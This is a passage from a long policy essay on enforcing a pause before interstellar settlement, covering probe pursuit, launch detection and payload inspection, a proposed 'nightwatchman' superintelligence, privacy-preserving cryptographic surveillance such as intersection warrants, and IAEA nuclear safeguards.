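| 99 | 99 | Never catches up | None |

If a launch is detected late, a pursuer can catch the probe only if it travels well below the pursuer's top speed. A slow probe needs little energy and is easier to launch unnoticed, so the defector must weigh that secrecy against the risk of being overtaken. A faster probe may be impossible to catch, but its launcher is conspicuous.

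The formula also assumes that the pursuer knows where to go. In the second row, the two craft meet about 3.3 light years from Earth. At that distance, if the pursuer's estimate of the defector's direction is off by one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree), the pursuer misses by about the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Even a good estimate would not help much against thousands of probes sent in different directions.

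Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015), in *Outrunning the law*, conclude that any reasonably sized space-faring group could escape a more powerful group's control relatively easily if it can expand its manufacturing to make full use of new resources. The weaker group would likely either flee at a significant fraction of light speed or expand rapidly and claim as much as it can. The powerful group could expand first to leave it nowhere to escape to. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe under transparency, the one with more resources completely pre-empts the other.

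This is somewhat reassuring for an alliance that holds most of the solar system's resources and can see what its rivals are doing. But if it stopped a defector by settling the stars first, the alliance would itself end the reflection period. It could instead keep fast interceptors ready and hope never to use them. But their launcher could also send settlers, so whoever controlled it would be the most capable potential defector in the solar system.

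### Seeing the rocket

Detection is thus most useful before departure or very soon after it. At present, leaving Earth requires burning a lot of propellant, often hundreds of tonnes, and the exhaust is extremely hot. The United States and Russia operate infrared satellites to detect it. Their sensors can use wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the atmosphere blocks most of the ground's infrared glow. Once a rocket has climbed above the thickest air, its exhaust stands out against a dark background. Both states built these satellites to warn of nuclear attack and would want to keep them even if no one agreed to a reflection period.

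Radar measures the position and speed of whatever reaches orbit, from which computers calculate its path. The US tracking network follows objects as small as about 10 centimetres in low orbit. Most launches leave from a few dozen known sites, where inspectors could be present, although ships and aircraft can launch some smaller rockets. Neither tracking nor inspection requires information about the private lives of people outside the launch industry.

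Tracking becomes much worse farther from Earth. The strength of a radar echo falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object as far away as the Moon returns an echo about 22 billion times weaker than it would from 1,000 kilometres. Telescopes can follow larger objects by reflected sunlight, but nobody keeps a complete public catalogue of craft in deep space. In January 2025 the Minor Planet Center, which catalogues asteroids, announced a new asteroid and withdrew it within a day because the object was a car that SpaceX had launched into orbit around the Sun in 2018.

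### Knowing what the rocket carries

Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, wanted to test small communications satellites. Each was a quarter of the size of a standard single-unit cubesat (a 10-centimetre cube), according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellite communications, refused permission because it feared that radar could not track such small objects well enough to avoid collisions. Swarm launched four anyway on an Indian rocket, on 12 January 2018 according to Teslarati. IEEE Spectrum's *Swarm wants to fly the sky with tiny cubesats* calls this the first illegal satellite launch.

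The rocket was in plain view, but In Compliance Magazine reports that the FCC learned only in March that the satellites were aboard. Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it. According to Fortune (2018), the company told the agency that its lawyers thought it might get authorisation afterwards. Fortune also reports that radar could track the satellites after all. The satellites stayed in Earth orbit, so a delay of almost two months did little harm. But in 54 days, a probe travelling at 20 per cent of light speed would cover about 1,900 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, more than ten times as far as Voyager 1 has gone since 1977.

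Swarm paid a $900,000 penalty and accepted a five-year compliance plan. In *Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, O'Rielly doubted that the sum was large enough to deter future violations, but he expected the bad publicity to do so. Neither a fine nor bad publicity would do much to deter someone who did not plan to do business on Earth again.

A different failure occurred on Beresheet, an Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in April 2019. It carried an archive of human knowledge supplied by the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit, which had also included thousands of dehydrated tardigrades without disclosing them before the launch. Tardigrades are animals usually less than a millimetre long that can survive drying out. The public learned about them in August. They almost certainly could not revive and reproduce on the Moon, but someone could send a small replicator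 into space undisclosed in the same way.

In Swarm's case the regulator had rejected the payload, but nobody stopped it from reaching the rocket. A check of permits at the launch site could have prevented this. The FCC seems to have drawn a similar lesson, since its April 2018 advisory included a note to launch providers about how removing an unauthorised payload might affect a launch. A permit check would have passed Beresheet, because the lander had permission and only its contents were undeclared. To find a hidden replicator, inspectors would have to open or scan the payload shortly before launch and then seal it. Companies would worry about revealing their designs, and governments would be very reluctant to let foreigners examine a spy satellite.

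Inspectors could at least prioritize craft by destination. Only five working probes have ever left on paths out of the solar system: Pioneer 10 and 11, Voyager 1 and 2, and New Horizons. At that rate, even an exhaustive examination of every craft leaving the solar system would take few resources. Inspectors could still miss a craft whose operators declare a destination inside the solar system but which later moves on, or one that delivers parts for another craft.

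### What space law already requires

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 provides some of the legal basis for such checks. Article VI makes states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies, so a government would be responsible if it let one of its companies launch a replicator. The appropriate state must also authorise and continually supervise private activities. But the treaty does not specify how thorough the supervision must be, and it creates no international inspectorate for payloads. The Swarm case also shows how oversight can fail when a launch involves more than one country, since the regulator was in the United States and the rocket was in India.

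The Registration Convention of 1975 requires a launching state to keep a register of the objects it sends into Earth orbit or beyond and to give the United Nations certain facts about each, including the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". These are due "as soon as practicable", which in practice means after the launch. A state could describe a replicator as a scientific probe and still come close to complying with the convention's wording, and nobody would have the right to inspect it.

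A reflection period would need new commitments, such as notice before launch and an agreed procedure for examining craft bound for deep space. 80,000 Hours warns that seriously delaying activity in space may require more agreement between countries than is feasible. Private companies stand to gain from a fast-growing industry, and governments worry about reconnaissance and about adversaries coming to dominate space. The warning applies less to a ban on interstellar replicators alone, because no company now earns money from them and no army depends on them. It applies fully to restrictions on the lunar and asteroid industries that might one day build them.

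### When the factory is no longer on Earth

Launches are conspicuous largely because the Earth has strong gravity and a thick atmosphere. Escaping the Earth takes a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second, while escaping the Moon takes 2.4 kilometres per second and about a twentieth of the energy per kilogram. Half a metre per second is enough to escape a rocky asteroid one kilometre across, so a spring could launch a probe from there. The probe would still need an engine to leave the solar system, but an electric engine could push it gently for years without producing a bright plume.

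A slow escape would not immediately defeat a reflection period. At Voyager 1's speed of about 17 kilometres per second, a probe would need around 75,000 years to cover the distance to Proxima, far longer than even the 10,000 years that MacAskill once imagined. To get there within 10,000 years, it would have to travel at about 127 kilometres per second. In the meantime, anyone who learned of the probe could overtake it with a faster craft, but if nobody saw it leave, the enforcers would not know to send one.

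A hidden factory that keeps growing is a more serious problem, because it could eventually build a fast launcher. The Effective Altruism Forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future* lists this among the ways one nation might get ahead. The nation would use the mining and manufacturing equipment it already had in space to expand slowly and stealthily until it reached a critical mass. Doubling helps hide the growth because most of it comes at the end. In Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury example, the planet would still look largely intact after 27 of the 31 years.

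Waste heat limits how well a factory could be hidden on an asteroid. A dark asteroid one kilometre across, at 2.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, absorbs roughly 150 megawatts of sunlight and radiates it again as infrared. A factory using another 10 megawatts would increase that infrared output by about 7 per cent, which an astronomer might attribute to an irregular shape or an error in the estimated size. A one-gigawatt factory would make the asteroid radiate nearly eight times as much heat as it would from sunlight alone. Astronomers could therefore use infrared telescopes to look for asteroids that are too warm, though they would find large factories more easily than small ones.

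The fast 5-kilogram probe described earlier would need 9.3 × 10¹⁵ joules. A small factory with a 10-megawatt power plant and a launcher of 50 per cent efficiency would have to store energy for about 59 years, accumulating as much as a four-megaton bomb releases. The launch would probably be visible across the solar system. A covert build-up therefore suits slow probes better than fast ones, at least until the factory is large enough to be detected anyway.

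As long as off-world industry needs chips and precision parts from Earth, those supplies are a chokepoint, and inspectors can compare shipments with what a mine or factory has declared. That chokepoint disappears once a factory can reproduce all its own parts. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty gives states a reciprocal right to visit one another's stations on the Moon and other celestial bodies after reasonable notice, which would help with inspecting known factories. But Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Space* (2025) describes a race to establish a permanent human presence on the Moon, and serious concerns that the first nation there might be able to keep others out despite the treaty. Such a nation could presumably keep inspectors out too.

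### A nightwatchman on every probe

All these measures target what leaves the solar system. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, published by the research group Forethought in August 2026, proposes a way to enforce rules after departure as well. Every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry an artificial superintelligence that polices the settlement the probe establishes. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

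The idea appears briefly in the space-governance supplement to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Colonies would carry a nightwatchman to prevent them from sending out probes to seize resources belonging to others. According to *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, a critical essay, the supplement also raises the possibility of distributing 10 per cent of space resources now, another 10 per cent in a century, another 10 per cent in a millennium and so on. Such a scheme would need something to guard the undistributed share for a very long time. Forethought notes that people at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute and others in the effective altruism movement discussed the idea before the supplement did.

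Forethought extends the nightwatchman's task beyond theft to three dangers: a wasteful race for resources, the creation of suffering on an astronomical scale, and physical catastrophes that might spread from one star system to all the others. The usual method of punishing crimes after they happen would fail because news of an attack on another galaxy might take millions of years to arrive. Forethought cites an observation that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, but a radio message to the nearest star takes more than four years.

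In rough outline, the nightwatchman would arrive with the first settlers and keep a decisive strategic advantage over everyone in the settlement. It would prevent forbidden acts and let no probe leave without a copy of the nightwatchman aboard. Residents would otherwise govern themselves as they like. They could ask it to enforce contracts with distant settlements, and legitimate authorities could send it new rules, though the expansion of the universe will eventually put some settlements beyond the reach of any message.

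To enforce a reflection period, the enforcement system would have to detect superweapons, departing spacecraft and attempts to disable it. Forethought thinks it might need to monitor every large industrial facility, the creation of other superintelligences, and the use of computing power. Forethought compares this with Bostrom's "freedom tags" and hopes that nobody would need to watch each individual. That hope is reasonable for detecting spacecraft but less convincing for detecting suffering, because if some of the inhabitants are minds running on computers, auditing those computations could amount to reading their minds. In Forethought's own example of a trade between galaxies, computers running copies of a person would look about the same from a distance as computers devoted to producing pleasure, so an inspector would have to examine what they were running.

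Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be much less than one. With one nightwatchman at each of the Milky Way's 250 billion stars, keeping the expected number below 0.01 would require each to have a lifetime failure chance of less than 4 in 100 trillion. Engineers could not establish such a low figure by testing. Forethought places its hopes in backups, error correction and formally verified software. Such software comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, but the proof cannot show that the specification was wise.

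Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal. It would lock in a set of rules. Rules that were too broad or too hard to change could block moral progress, while rogue groups would get around rules that were too narrow and rewrite rules that were too easy to change. Identical nightwatchmen might all share the same fault, but varying their designs would raise the chance that at least one was defective. Some people would also consider the arrangement incompatible with freedom, self-determination or privacy. As a partial remedy, the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nothing would be left to prevent suffering within each galaxy.

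Forethought's support is conditional, and it would probably oppose the proposal if no one can guarantee that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. It says nobody should trust any present government with this power, because a system built to stop terrorists could also find dissidents. It expects provably secure AI with a precisely limited remit to be possible eventually, and it cites structured transparency, under which a monitor reveals only agreed facts, as a rough outline of how this might work.

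The proposal cannot replace a reflection period, because giving a superintelligence permanent power over every settlement would itself be irreversible. Forethought says launches might have to wait until people have reflected enough to decide on the design and the rules. It accepts that very slow probes, and probes that cannot replicate, pose no threat even without a nightwatchman. But it warns against sending capable probes first and nightwatchmen later, since the settlers might outrun or overpower the nightwatchmen. Somebody would still have to check every capable probe before it left the solar system.

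## Structured transparency, or learning one fact without seeing the rest

A bomb-sniffing dog at an airport can alert its handler to explosives in a suitcase without revealing anything else inside. Opening the suitcase would reveal much more, as would opening a spacecraft to look for a hidden replicator. Companies and governments might accept an inspection that revealed one fact and kept everything else private.

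In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the dog to illustrate what they call structured transparency. A system is structurally transparent to the extent that it enforces standards, fixed in advance, for who may learn what, when and for what use. In a secret ballot, a much older example, the public learns the count but nobody learns how a neighbour voted. The standards need not be good ones. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that a malevolent organisation could analyse people's online activity in perfectly encrypted form and still use the results to manipulate them.

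### Five components and the problems behind them

Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five components and explain them by analogy to sending a letter. The last column of the table applies them to an imaginary launch-site scanner that checks whether a spacecraft's contents match its owner's declaration.

| Component | What it guarantees | Letter | Payload scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
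| Input privacy | Whoever processes the information cannot read it | The envelope | The operator never sees the scan |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work backwards from the result to learn more | Leaving sensitive details out of the letter | The only possible results are "match" and "no match" |
| Input verification | The information comes from a trusted source | The signature | The scan is of this spacecraft and not a substitute |
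| Output verification | The processing followed the agreed method | The wax seal | The agreed program produced the result |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the arrangement without authority | A safe with a combination lock | New questions need the consent of agreed parties |

Not every system needs all five. A sniffer dog keeps the contents of a bag private, but its handler cannot check why it reacted. Its governance can also fail if the police retrain the dog to find cash. Every search would then also reveal whether a passenger is carrying cash, and passengers would have no way of noticing the change.

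The framework responds to three problems. The copy problem is that anyone who receives information can usually pass it on or use it for something else. The bundling problem is that one fact often comes attached to others. A driving licence shows a barman much more than the holder's age, and he would not trust a date of birth cut out of the card. The recursive oversight problem is that a supervisor can guard against the first two problems, but then sees everything and could misuse it.

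Trask and colleagues think digital tools can handle many cases of bundling and recursive oversight elegantly. For example, an auditor could test encrypted accounts for signs of fraud without reading them. They say the copy problem "can never truly be solved", but that technical tools combined with law can limit the harm. A companion paper by some of the same people, *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023), adds a fourth obstacle, the edit problem. Whoever stores information might alter it before sending it, and the recipient would not know.

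*Revealing the Landscape of Privacy-Enhancing Technologies in the Context of Data Markets* (2021), a survey, is more optimistic that some forms of secure computation can address copying, because the buyer receives only the result of a calculation and the owner keeps the data. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as copying. Encryption can stop a recipient from copying the raw records, but not from copying the answer once they have read it. In law enforcement, the answer may be the most sensitive part because it names a suspect.

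### Computing on data that nobody can read

*Secure multi-party computation* lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing the data to one another. Suppose three laboratories hold 20, 35 and 45 kilograms of a restricted material, and a treaty limits their combined stock to 120 kilograms. Each laboratory splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two.

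| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C | Secret stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure | 71 | −90 | 39 | 20 |
| B's figure | −14 | 60 | −11 | 35 |
| C's figure | 8 | 22 | 15 | 45 |
| Total | 65 | −8 | 43 | 100 |

Each laboratory adds up the pieces it holds and announces only that total. The three totals come to 100, so the laboratories are within the limit, and none of them has seen another's figure. More elaborate versions can in theory carry out any computation.

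The example also shows why input privacy is not enough. If A and B share their figures with each other, they can subtract their combined 55 from the total of 100 and learn C's figure without breaking any encryption. *Differential privacy*, the main technical remedy, adds a random error to published results so that no single contributor affects them much. It works well for statistics about thousands of people but is of little use for identifying one defector, because it is designed to hide individuals.

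*Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer. In a toy version, a laboratory disguises 20 and 35 by adding the secret numbers 1,000 and 2,000. A contractor adds the disguised figures and returns 3,055, and the laboratory subtracts 3,000 to get 55. Real schemes also allow multiplication, which together with addition is enough to build any computation. But they hide each number partly with random noise that grows as the calculation proceeds, and reducing the noise during a long calculation takes a lot of computing.

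A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Alice wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that a red ball and a green ball are different colours. Ben hides both behind his back, decides whether to swap them and shows them again. Alice then tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. Repeated correct answers convince Ben that the colours differ, but he still does not know which ball is red. Someone with a digital licence could similarly prove that they were old enough to drink without revealing their date of birth, although the proof would not show that the licence belonged to them.

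The amount of computation required depends heavily on the method and the task. According to Trask and colleagues, homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks, while multi-party computation requires less but makes the parties exchange many more messages. Zero-knowledge proofs usually take little computation to check but a lot to produce. Simple look-ups are already practical. Since 2024, Apple has used homomorphic encryption to let an iPhone check an unknown caller's number against a server's database without revealing the number to the server.

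Running a large AI model on encrypted video of a whole population would take enormously more computing power. A system on that scale would probably use secure enclaves instead. These are sealed areas of a processor that decrypt data internally and are designed to keep the machine's operator out. Enclaves are much faster, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken several designs.

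### The intersection warrant

The best-developed surveillance example is the case of the High Country Bandits, two robbers who held up 16 rural banks in Arizona and Colorado, according to HuffPost's *Is Data Hoarding Necessary for Lawful Surveillance?* Someone had seen one of them using a mobile phone, so the FBI obtained tower dumps, which are lists of every phone that connected to a given mobile tower during a given period. The lists for three robberies held about 150,000 numbers, and only one number appeared in all three. *Privacy in the Dumps* (Lux, 2020) instead reports four dumps and two phones that appeared near all four robberies. In both accounts, the FBI also collected the numbers of nearly 150,000 bystanders.

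In *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum (2014) designed an "intersection warrant" that would find the same phone without exposing the bystanders. It uses *private set intersection*, which finds the entries that several lists share while keeping the other entries secret. Scrambling the phone numbers with a publicly known formula would not keep them secret, because a computer could scramble all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

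The method instead relies on encryption that several agencies can apply in any order. Suppose one agency encrypts a number by cubing it and taking the remainder after division by 23, and another does the same with the seventh power. If the number is 5, the first agency gets 10, and the second turns that 10 into 14. If the second agency goes first, it gets 17, and the first turns that 17 into 14 as well. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody can feasibly reverse the process without knowing the secret powers.

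A follow-up paper, Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, sets out the procedure:

1. A repository holds the phone records, encrypted under the keys of several government agencies. This encryption includes fresh randomness each time, so the same phone number looks different in every list and nobody can match the entries.
2. The agencies agree on which lists to compare. Each agency in turn removes its own layer of random encryption from every entry and adds a layer of the order-independent kind, using a temporary key. The other agencies' layers keep the phone numbers hidden throughout.
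3. Once every agency has done this, identical phone numbers have identical encrypted forms. The agencies can now see which entries match, though they still cannot read them.
4. If there are far more matches than expected, any one agency can delete its temporary key, and then nobody can read any of them.
5. Otherwise the agencies jointly decrypt the entries that appear in every list, and afterwards they delete the temporary keys.

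HuffPost describes how a court could control this, with the judge setting how many lists a number must appear in and the maximum number of phones the warrant may reveal. Unlocking any record would require an intelligence agency, the judge and a legislative oversight body to all take part. If the chosen times and places coincided with three concerts by the same singer, thousands of fans might match, and the search would stop without naming any of them.

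The judge's threshold greatly affects how many phones match by chance. Suppose each of three lists contained a random 50,000 of a region's 5 million phones. About five phones would appear in all three lists by chance, but about 1,500 would appear in at least two. Distant rural towers would share far fewer phones, which helps explain why the FBI's search worked so well.

The first version of the program took 116.2 minutes to process 150,000 records on three computers. The 2016 version cut this to 10.5 minutes by handling many records in parallel on better machines. Quartz's *Researchers say you can surveil everyone and see only the criminals* reports that one US National Security Agency programme could capture up to 5 billion phone-location records a day. At the 2016 speed, about 240 groups of three servers could process that many each day. The computing required would therefore not prevent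 a government from running intersections on everyone, every day, so the protection has to come from the limits in each warrant and from agencies willing to refuse.

Segal and colleagues extended the approach to contact chaining, in which investigators trace whom a suspect has called, whom those people have called, and so on. If everyone has 30 contacts, three steps reach 27,000 people. One call to a popular pizza restaurant can add all its other recent customers. The protocol collects these contacts in encrypted form, which took under two minutes for 27,000 entries. The agencies can then intersect them with other lists and reveal only the few people who appear in all of them.

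An intersection warrant still exposes innocent people who were near every robbery, such as a courier who served all the banks, and it misses a robber who leaves his phone at home. It also needs several related events to compare. When a man robbed a single credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police obtained a warrant for Google's data on phones within 150 metres. National Law Review's *Your Location Data Is Now Your Own* (2026) recounts that Google first supplied anonymised data on 19 accounts, then wider movements for nine of them, and finally three names. The detectives narrowed the list themselves, without returning to a judge.

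One of the names was Okello Chatrie, who later pleaded guilty but reserved the right to challenge the search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the police conducted a search when they acquired his location data, under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. His supposedly anonymous track showed him heading towards a residential area after the robbery. A track that ends at someone's front door can identify them without a name, so removing names gives much weaker protection than the encrypted matching that Segal and colleagues propose.

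### Drexler's building blocks

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested the name "structured transparency". His essay *Security without Dystopia* describes controls that designers could combine. A *query budget* limits how many questions investigators may ask, and *query filters* block certain kinds of question. *Time windows* might open recent data to investigators and seal older records, or delay access to sensitive information until it is no longer tactically useful. *Multi-key permissions* require several parties to approve a sensitive action, and overseers can withdraw a permission after abuse. Redaction removes identifying details, which someone with authority can later restore.

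Drexler combines these in a sketch of a system for detecting hijackings, bombings or biological attacks. AI systems work inside a sealed environment with access to rich sources of information. They may follow any clue, but they can report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can then ask a limited number of questions about that case. Substantial evidence of a serious threat allows access to more information, much as a subpoena would, and decision-makers receive only what they need to act.

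Drexler does not put numbers on the query budget. Suppose a country of 50 million people allows its investigators to search 2,000 people a year. A corrupt official who misused the entire budget would need 25,000 years to search everyone once, which rules out mass surveillance through the official channel. But 2,000 searches would easily cover every member of parliament, all the senior judges and several hundred journalists, so a budget does much less to protect the people an abusive government would most want to watch.

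The budget also has to count the people revealed rather than the questions asked, because a single request for the names of everyone at a demonstration could expose 100,000 people. Yes-or-no answers reveal much less, but 26 of them can single out one person from 50 million if each halves the remaining group.

A tight search budget would leave most flags unexamined at the error rates in the earlier example of universal surveillance. At those rates, a country of 50 million would have 50 undeterrable attackers, and the machine would produce about 50,000 flags a year. Investigators with 2,000 searches could examine only 4 per cent of the flags, and if they chose at random they would find about two of the 50 attackers. Examining the most suspicious flags first would help. Raising the budget to 50,000 would let investigators examine every flag, but a corrupt official could then search one person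 in a thousand each year.

The other controls involve similar compromises. If a system deletes its data after 30 days, a new government that seizes it gets a month of records on everyone instead of a decade's worth, but the deletion also removes early signs of projects that take years. Sealing old records preserves those signs, but protects people only while the records stay sealed. If three key-holders each had an independent 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request, all three would approve it one time in a thousand. If one government appointed all three, their decisions would no longer be independent, so the choice of key-holders matters at least as much as their number.

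### Someone still has to collect the data

All these tools restrict what leaves a system, but somebody still has to put the data in. The intersection warrant largely avoids this problem because phone companies already hold the tower records. Segal and colleagues limit their proposal to records that businesses hold and say they do not support backdoors into personal devices. To prevent the glass bomb, the police would need footage of what everyone does at home, which no company holds. Encryption could better protect people from the operator of Bostrom's "freedom tags", but everyone would still have to wear a camera and a microphone.

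An encrypted archive also tempts people to misuse it for as long as it exists. HuffPost warns that an insider could leak a central store of phone records or sell it to a foreign state or a criminal gang. Splitting the keys protects against a single dishonest employee, but the key-holders, or replacements appointed by a new government, can still open years of records at once if they all agree.

With on-device analysis, a sensor would examine its own recordings, delete them and transmit only an alert. A later government would have no archive of past recordings to search, but whoever controlled the software updates could change what the sensor looked for from then on. The people around the sensor would need a way to verify which program it was running. A defector might also deceive the sensor by staging a scene in front of it, since a digital signature can show which camera made a recording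 but not whether the scene was staged.

### Threats that nobody has described

A sniffer dog detects the explosives it has learned to recognise and would ignore a bag of glass, metal and batteries. Query filters and intersection warrants likewise require someone to specify in advance what to look for. The FBI caught the bandits by using three earlier robberies to make that specification. Those enforcing a reflection period cannot wait for three escaped probes or three plagues to learn what to look for.

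When an act is already forbidden, investigators can often specify in advance what to look for. A payload scanner could look for undeclared machinery, and specialists in nuclear-warhead inspection and DNA screening are working on comparable tests. Bostrom's argument for universal surveillance, however, concerns inventions that nobody has foreseen, so no one can design a test for them.

Drexler's pattern discovery is a possible reply. An AI system inside the sealed environment could start from a general description, such as preparations to kill large numbers of people, instead of a list of weapons. It could then work out for itself that an unfamiliar combination of purchases, experiments and messages fitted that description. It could use all the raw data and report only its conclusion. This is more plausible than it was a few years ago, because current AI models can follow such general instructions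 and know a good deal of science.

The system would still have to distinguish a new weapon from the far larger number of new things that are harmless. As with the panopticon, mock attacks could not measure how often it missed methods nobody had imagined. A zero-knowledge proof could establish that the agreed program had produced an alert, but not that the alert was correct. A general description of mass killing would also miss defectors who wish nobody any harm, as might be true of people preparing to settle another star system. The system would need a separate description of that offence, and each broad description added would expand the grounds for reporting people.

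The bundling problem returns when the system raises an alarm. Drexler proposes that it report relevant evidence without exposing all the clues behind it. With a known explosive, the name of the substance and an address may be enough for the police to act. If the system flags a possible new kind of weapon, a short alert gives investigators little basis for deciding whether the alert is right. They can raid someone's home on the alert alone, or they can ask to see the reasoning, which would probably mean reading that person's notes and conversations. Many of the people they investigated would be scientists and inventors, because trying new things is part of their ordinary work.

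## Arms-control verification of materials and sites

Arms inspectors have established narrow facts about secretive places for more than half a century, and they seldom need to read anyone's notes or conversations. A state declares its materials and sites, inspectors check the declaration, and other methods are used to look for anything the state left out. Some of these methods need no cooperation, because states can observe one another from a distance with satellites, seismometers and other *national technical means*. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contrasts such unilateral methods with cooperative ones, in which the inspected state actively tries to show that it is complying.

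Arms-control inspectors can ignore nearly everyone, because hardly anyone owns plutonium or a missile factory. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that civil nuclear material is not used in weapons. In 2025 it maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The cameras point at places such as fuel ponds and storerooms. The agency also made nearly 3,000 field verifications that year and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The IAEA counted just over 1,300 facilities and other locations where its inspectors worked in 2024.

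### Counting nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other members to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Safeguards begin with bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 120 and ships out 90, it should have 530 left. If inspectors find 527, the 3-kilogram difference is called "material unaccounted for" and may be due to measurement error or theft.

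Inspectors rarely measure everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans that should each contain a kilogram of plutonium, but someone has replaced eight with dummies. An inspector who tests 83 cans at random has about a 50 per cent chance of picking at least one dummy, and testing 250 raises that to about 90 per cent.

The IAEA defines a *significant quantity* in its safeguards glossary as roughly the amount of nuclear material that might be enough to make an explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium, the figure is 8 kilograms. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”*, warns that a bomb can be made with less, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms. A thief who took only four cans would have a 32 per cent chance of escaping the inspector who tested 250 cans. The inspector would have to test about 438 to restore the 90 per cent chance of detection.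 Moore estimates that halving the figure for plutonium would require inspections about twice as often, which is a political problem because the agency is chronically short of money.

Inspectors must notice a theft sooner when the thief would need less time to make bomb parts. The table combines the glossary's estimates with the agency's usual detection goals.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make metal bomb parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
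|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

According to the agency guidance in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, detection time should roughly match conversion time. For metal, detection time is longer, so a state that had prepared everything else in advance could turn stolen metal into bomb parts before inspectors were due to detect the theft.

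Plants that process plutonium in liquids and powders are harder still to check, because inspectors have no cans to count. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. If its yearly balance were accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms. Inspectors who relied on that balance alone, and accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a loss only if it reached about 263 kilograms, or 33 significant quantities. Monthly balances of the same accuracy would cut that threshold to about 22 kilograms a month, which is still enough for more than one bomb.

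Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A seal on a container shows whether anyone has opened it since the last measurement, so nobody has to measure the contents again. The agency verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025. Cameras record movements where operators need regular access, and their housings are designed to show tampering. The glossary lists ways an operator might defeat these measures, including putting dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones and borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors have gone. One way to counter borrowing is to inspect both plants at the same time.

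Inspectors use *environmental sampling* to look for undeclared activities rather than missing stock. They wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories measure the isotopes in particles too small to see. The samples reveal nothing about workers' private lives. Particles of highly enriched uranium in a plant that has declared only low enrichment need an explanation, which may be innocent. When inspectors found such particles in Iran in 2003, Iran attributed them to contaminated second-hand centrifuge parts, and later tests on parts from Pakistan largely supported this.

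### Searching for what nobody declared

Before 1991, the IAEA regularly inspected the material Iraq had declared at the Tuwaitha nuclear centre. After the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspections had checked the declared material but had done little to establish whether the declaration was complete.

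In 1993 the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, which led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997. A state that accepts the protocol declares much more, including uranium mines, centrifuge manufacture and the use of every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can ask to visit such places and can take environmental samples there. They usually give 24 hours' notice, but can give as little as two hours if they are already on the site.

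The agency also maps "acquisition paths", the sequences of steps a state could take to obtain material for one bomb. One path might start with diverted reactor fuel, continue with secret chemical processing and end at a hidden workshop that makes plutonium metal. The glossary specifies that this analysis involves no judgement about a state's intentions. Inspectors therefore have much less reason to monitor officials' private conversations and can look for the equipment each step requires.

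If the agency finds no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can draw a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In June 2026 the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, counted 75 states with that conclusion and 63 others that had the protocol in force but were still being evaluated. A broader conclusion rests on finding no contrary evidence, so a sufficiently small and well-hidden workshop could go undetected.

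Inspectors can uncover undeclared nuclear work long after it took place. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, but it could not determine whether the material used there was still outside safeguards. A delay of two decades is far too long if the aim is to stop a weapon from being built.

### Explosions, missile factories and chemical plants

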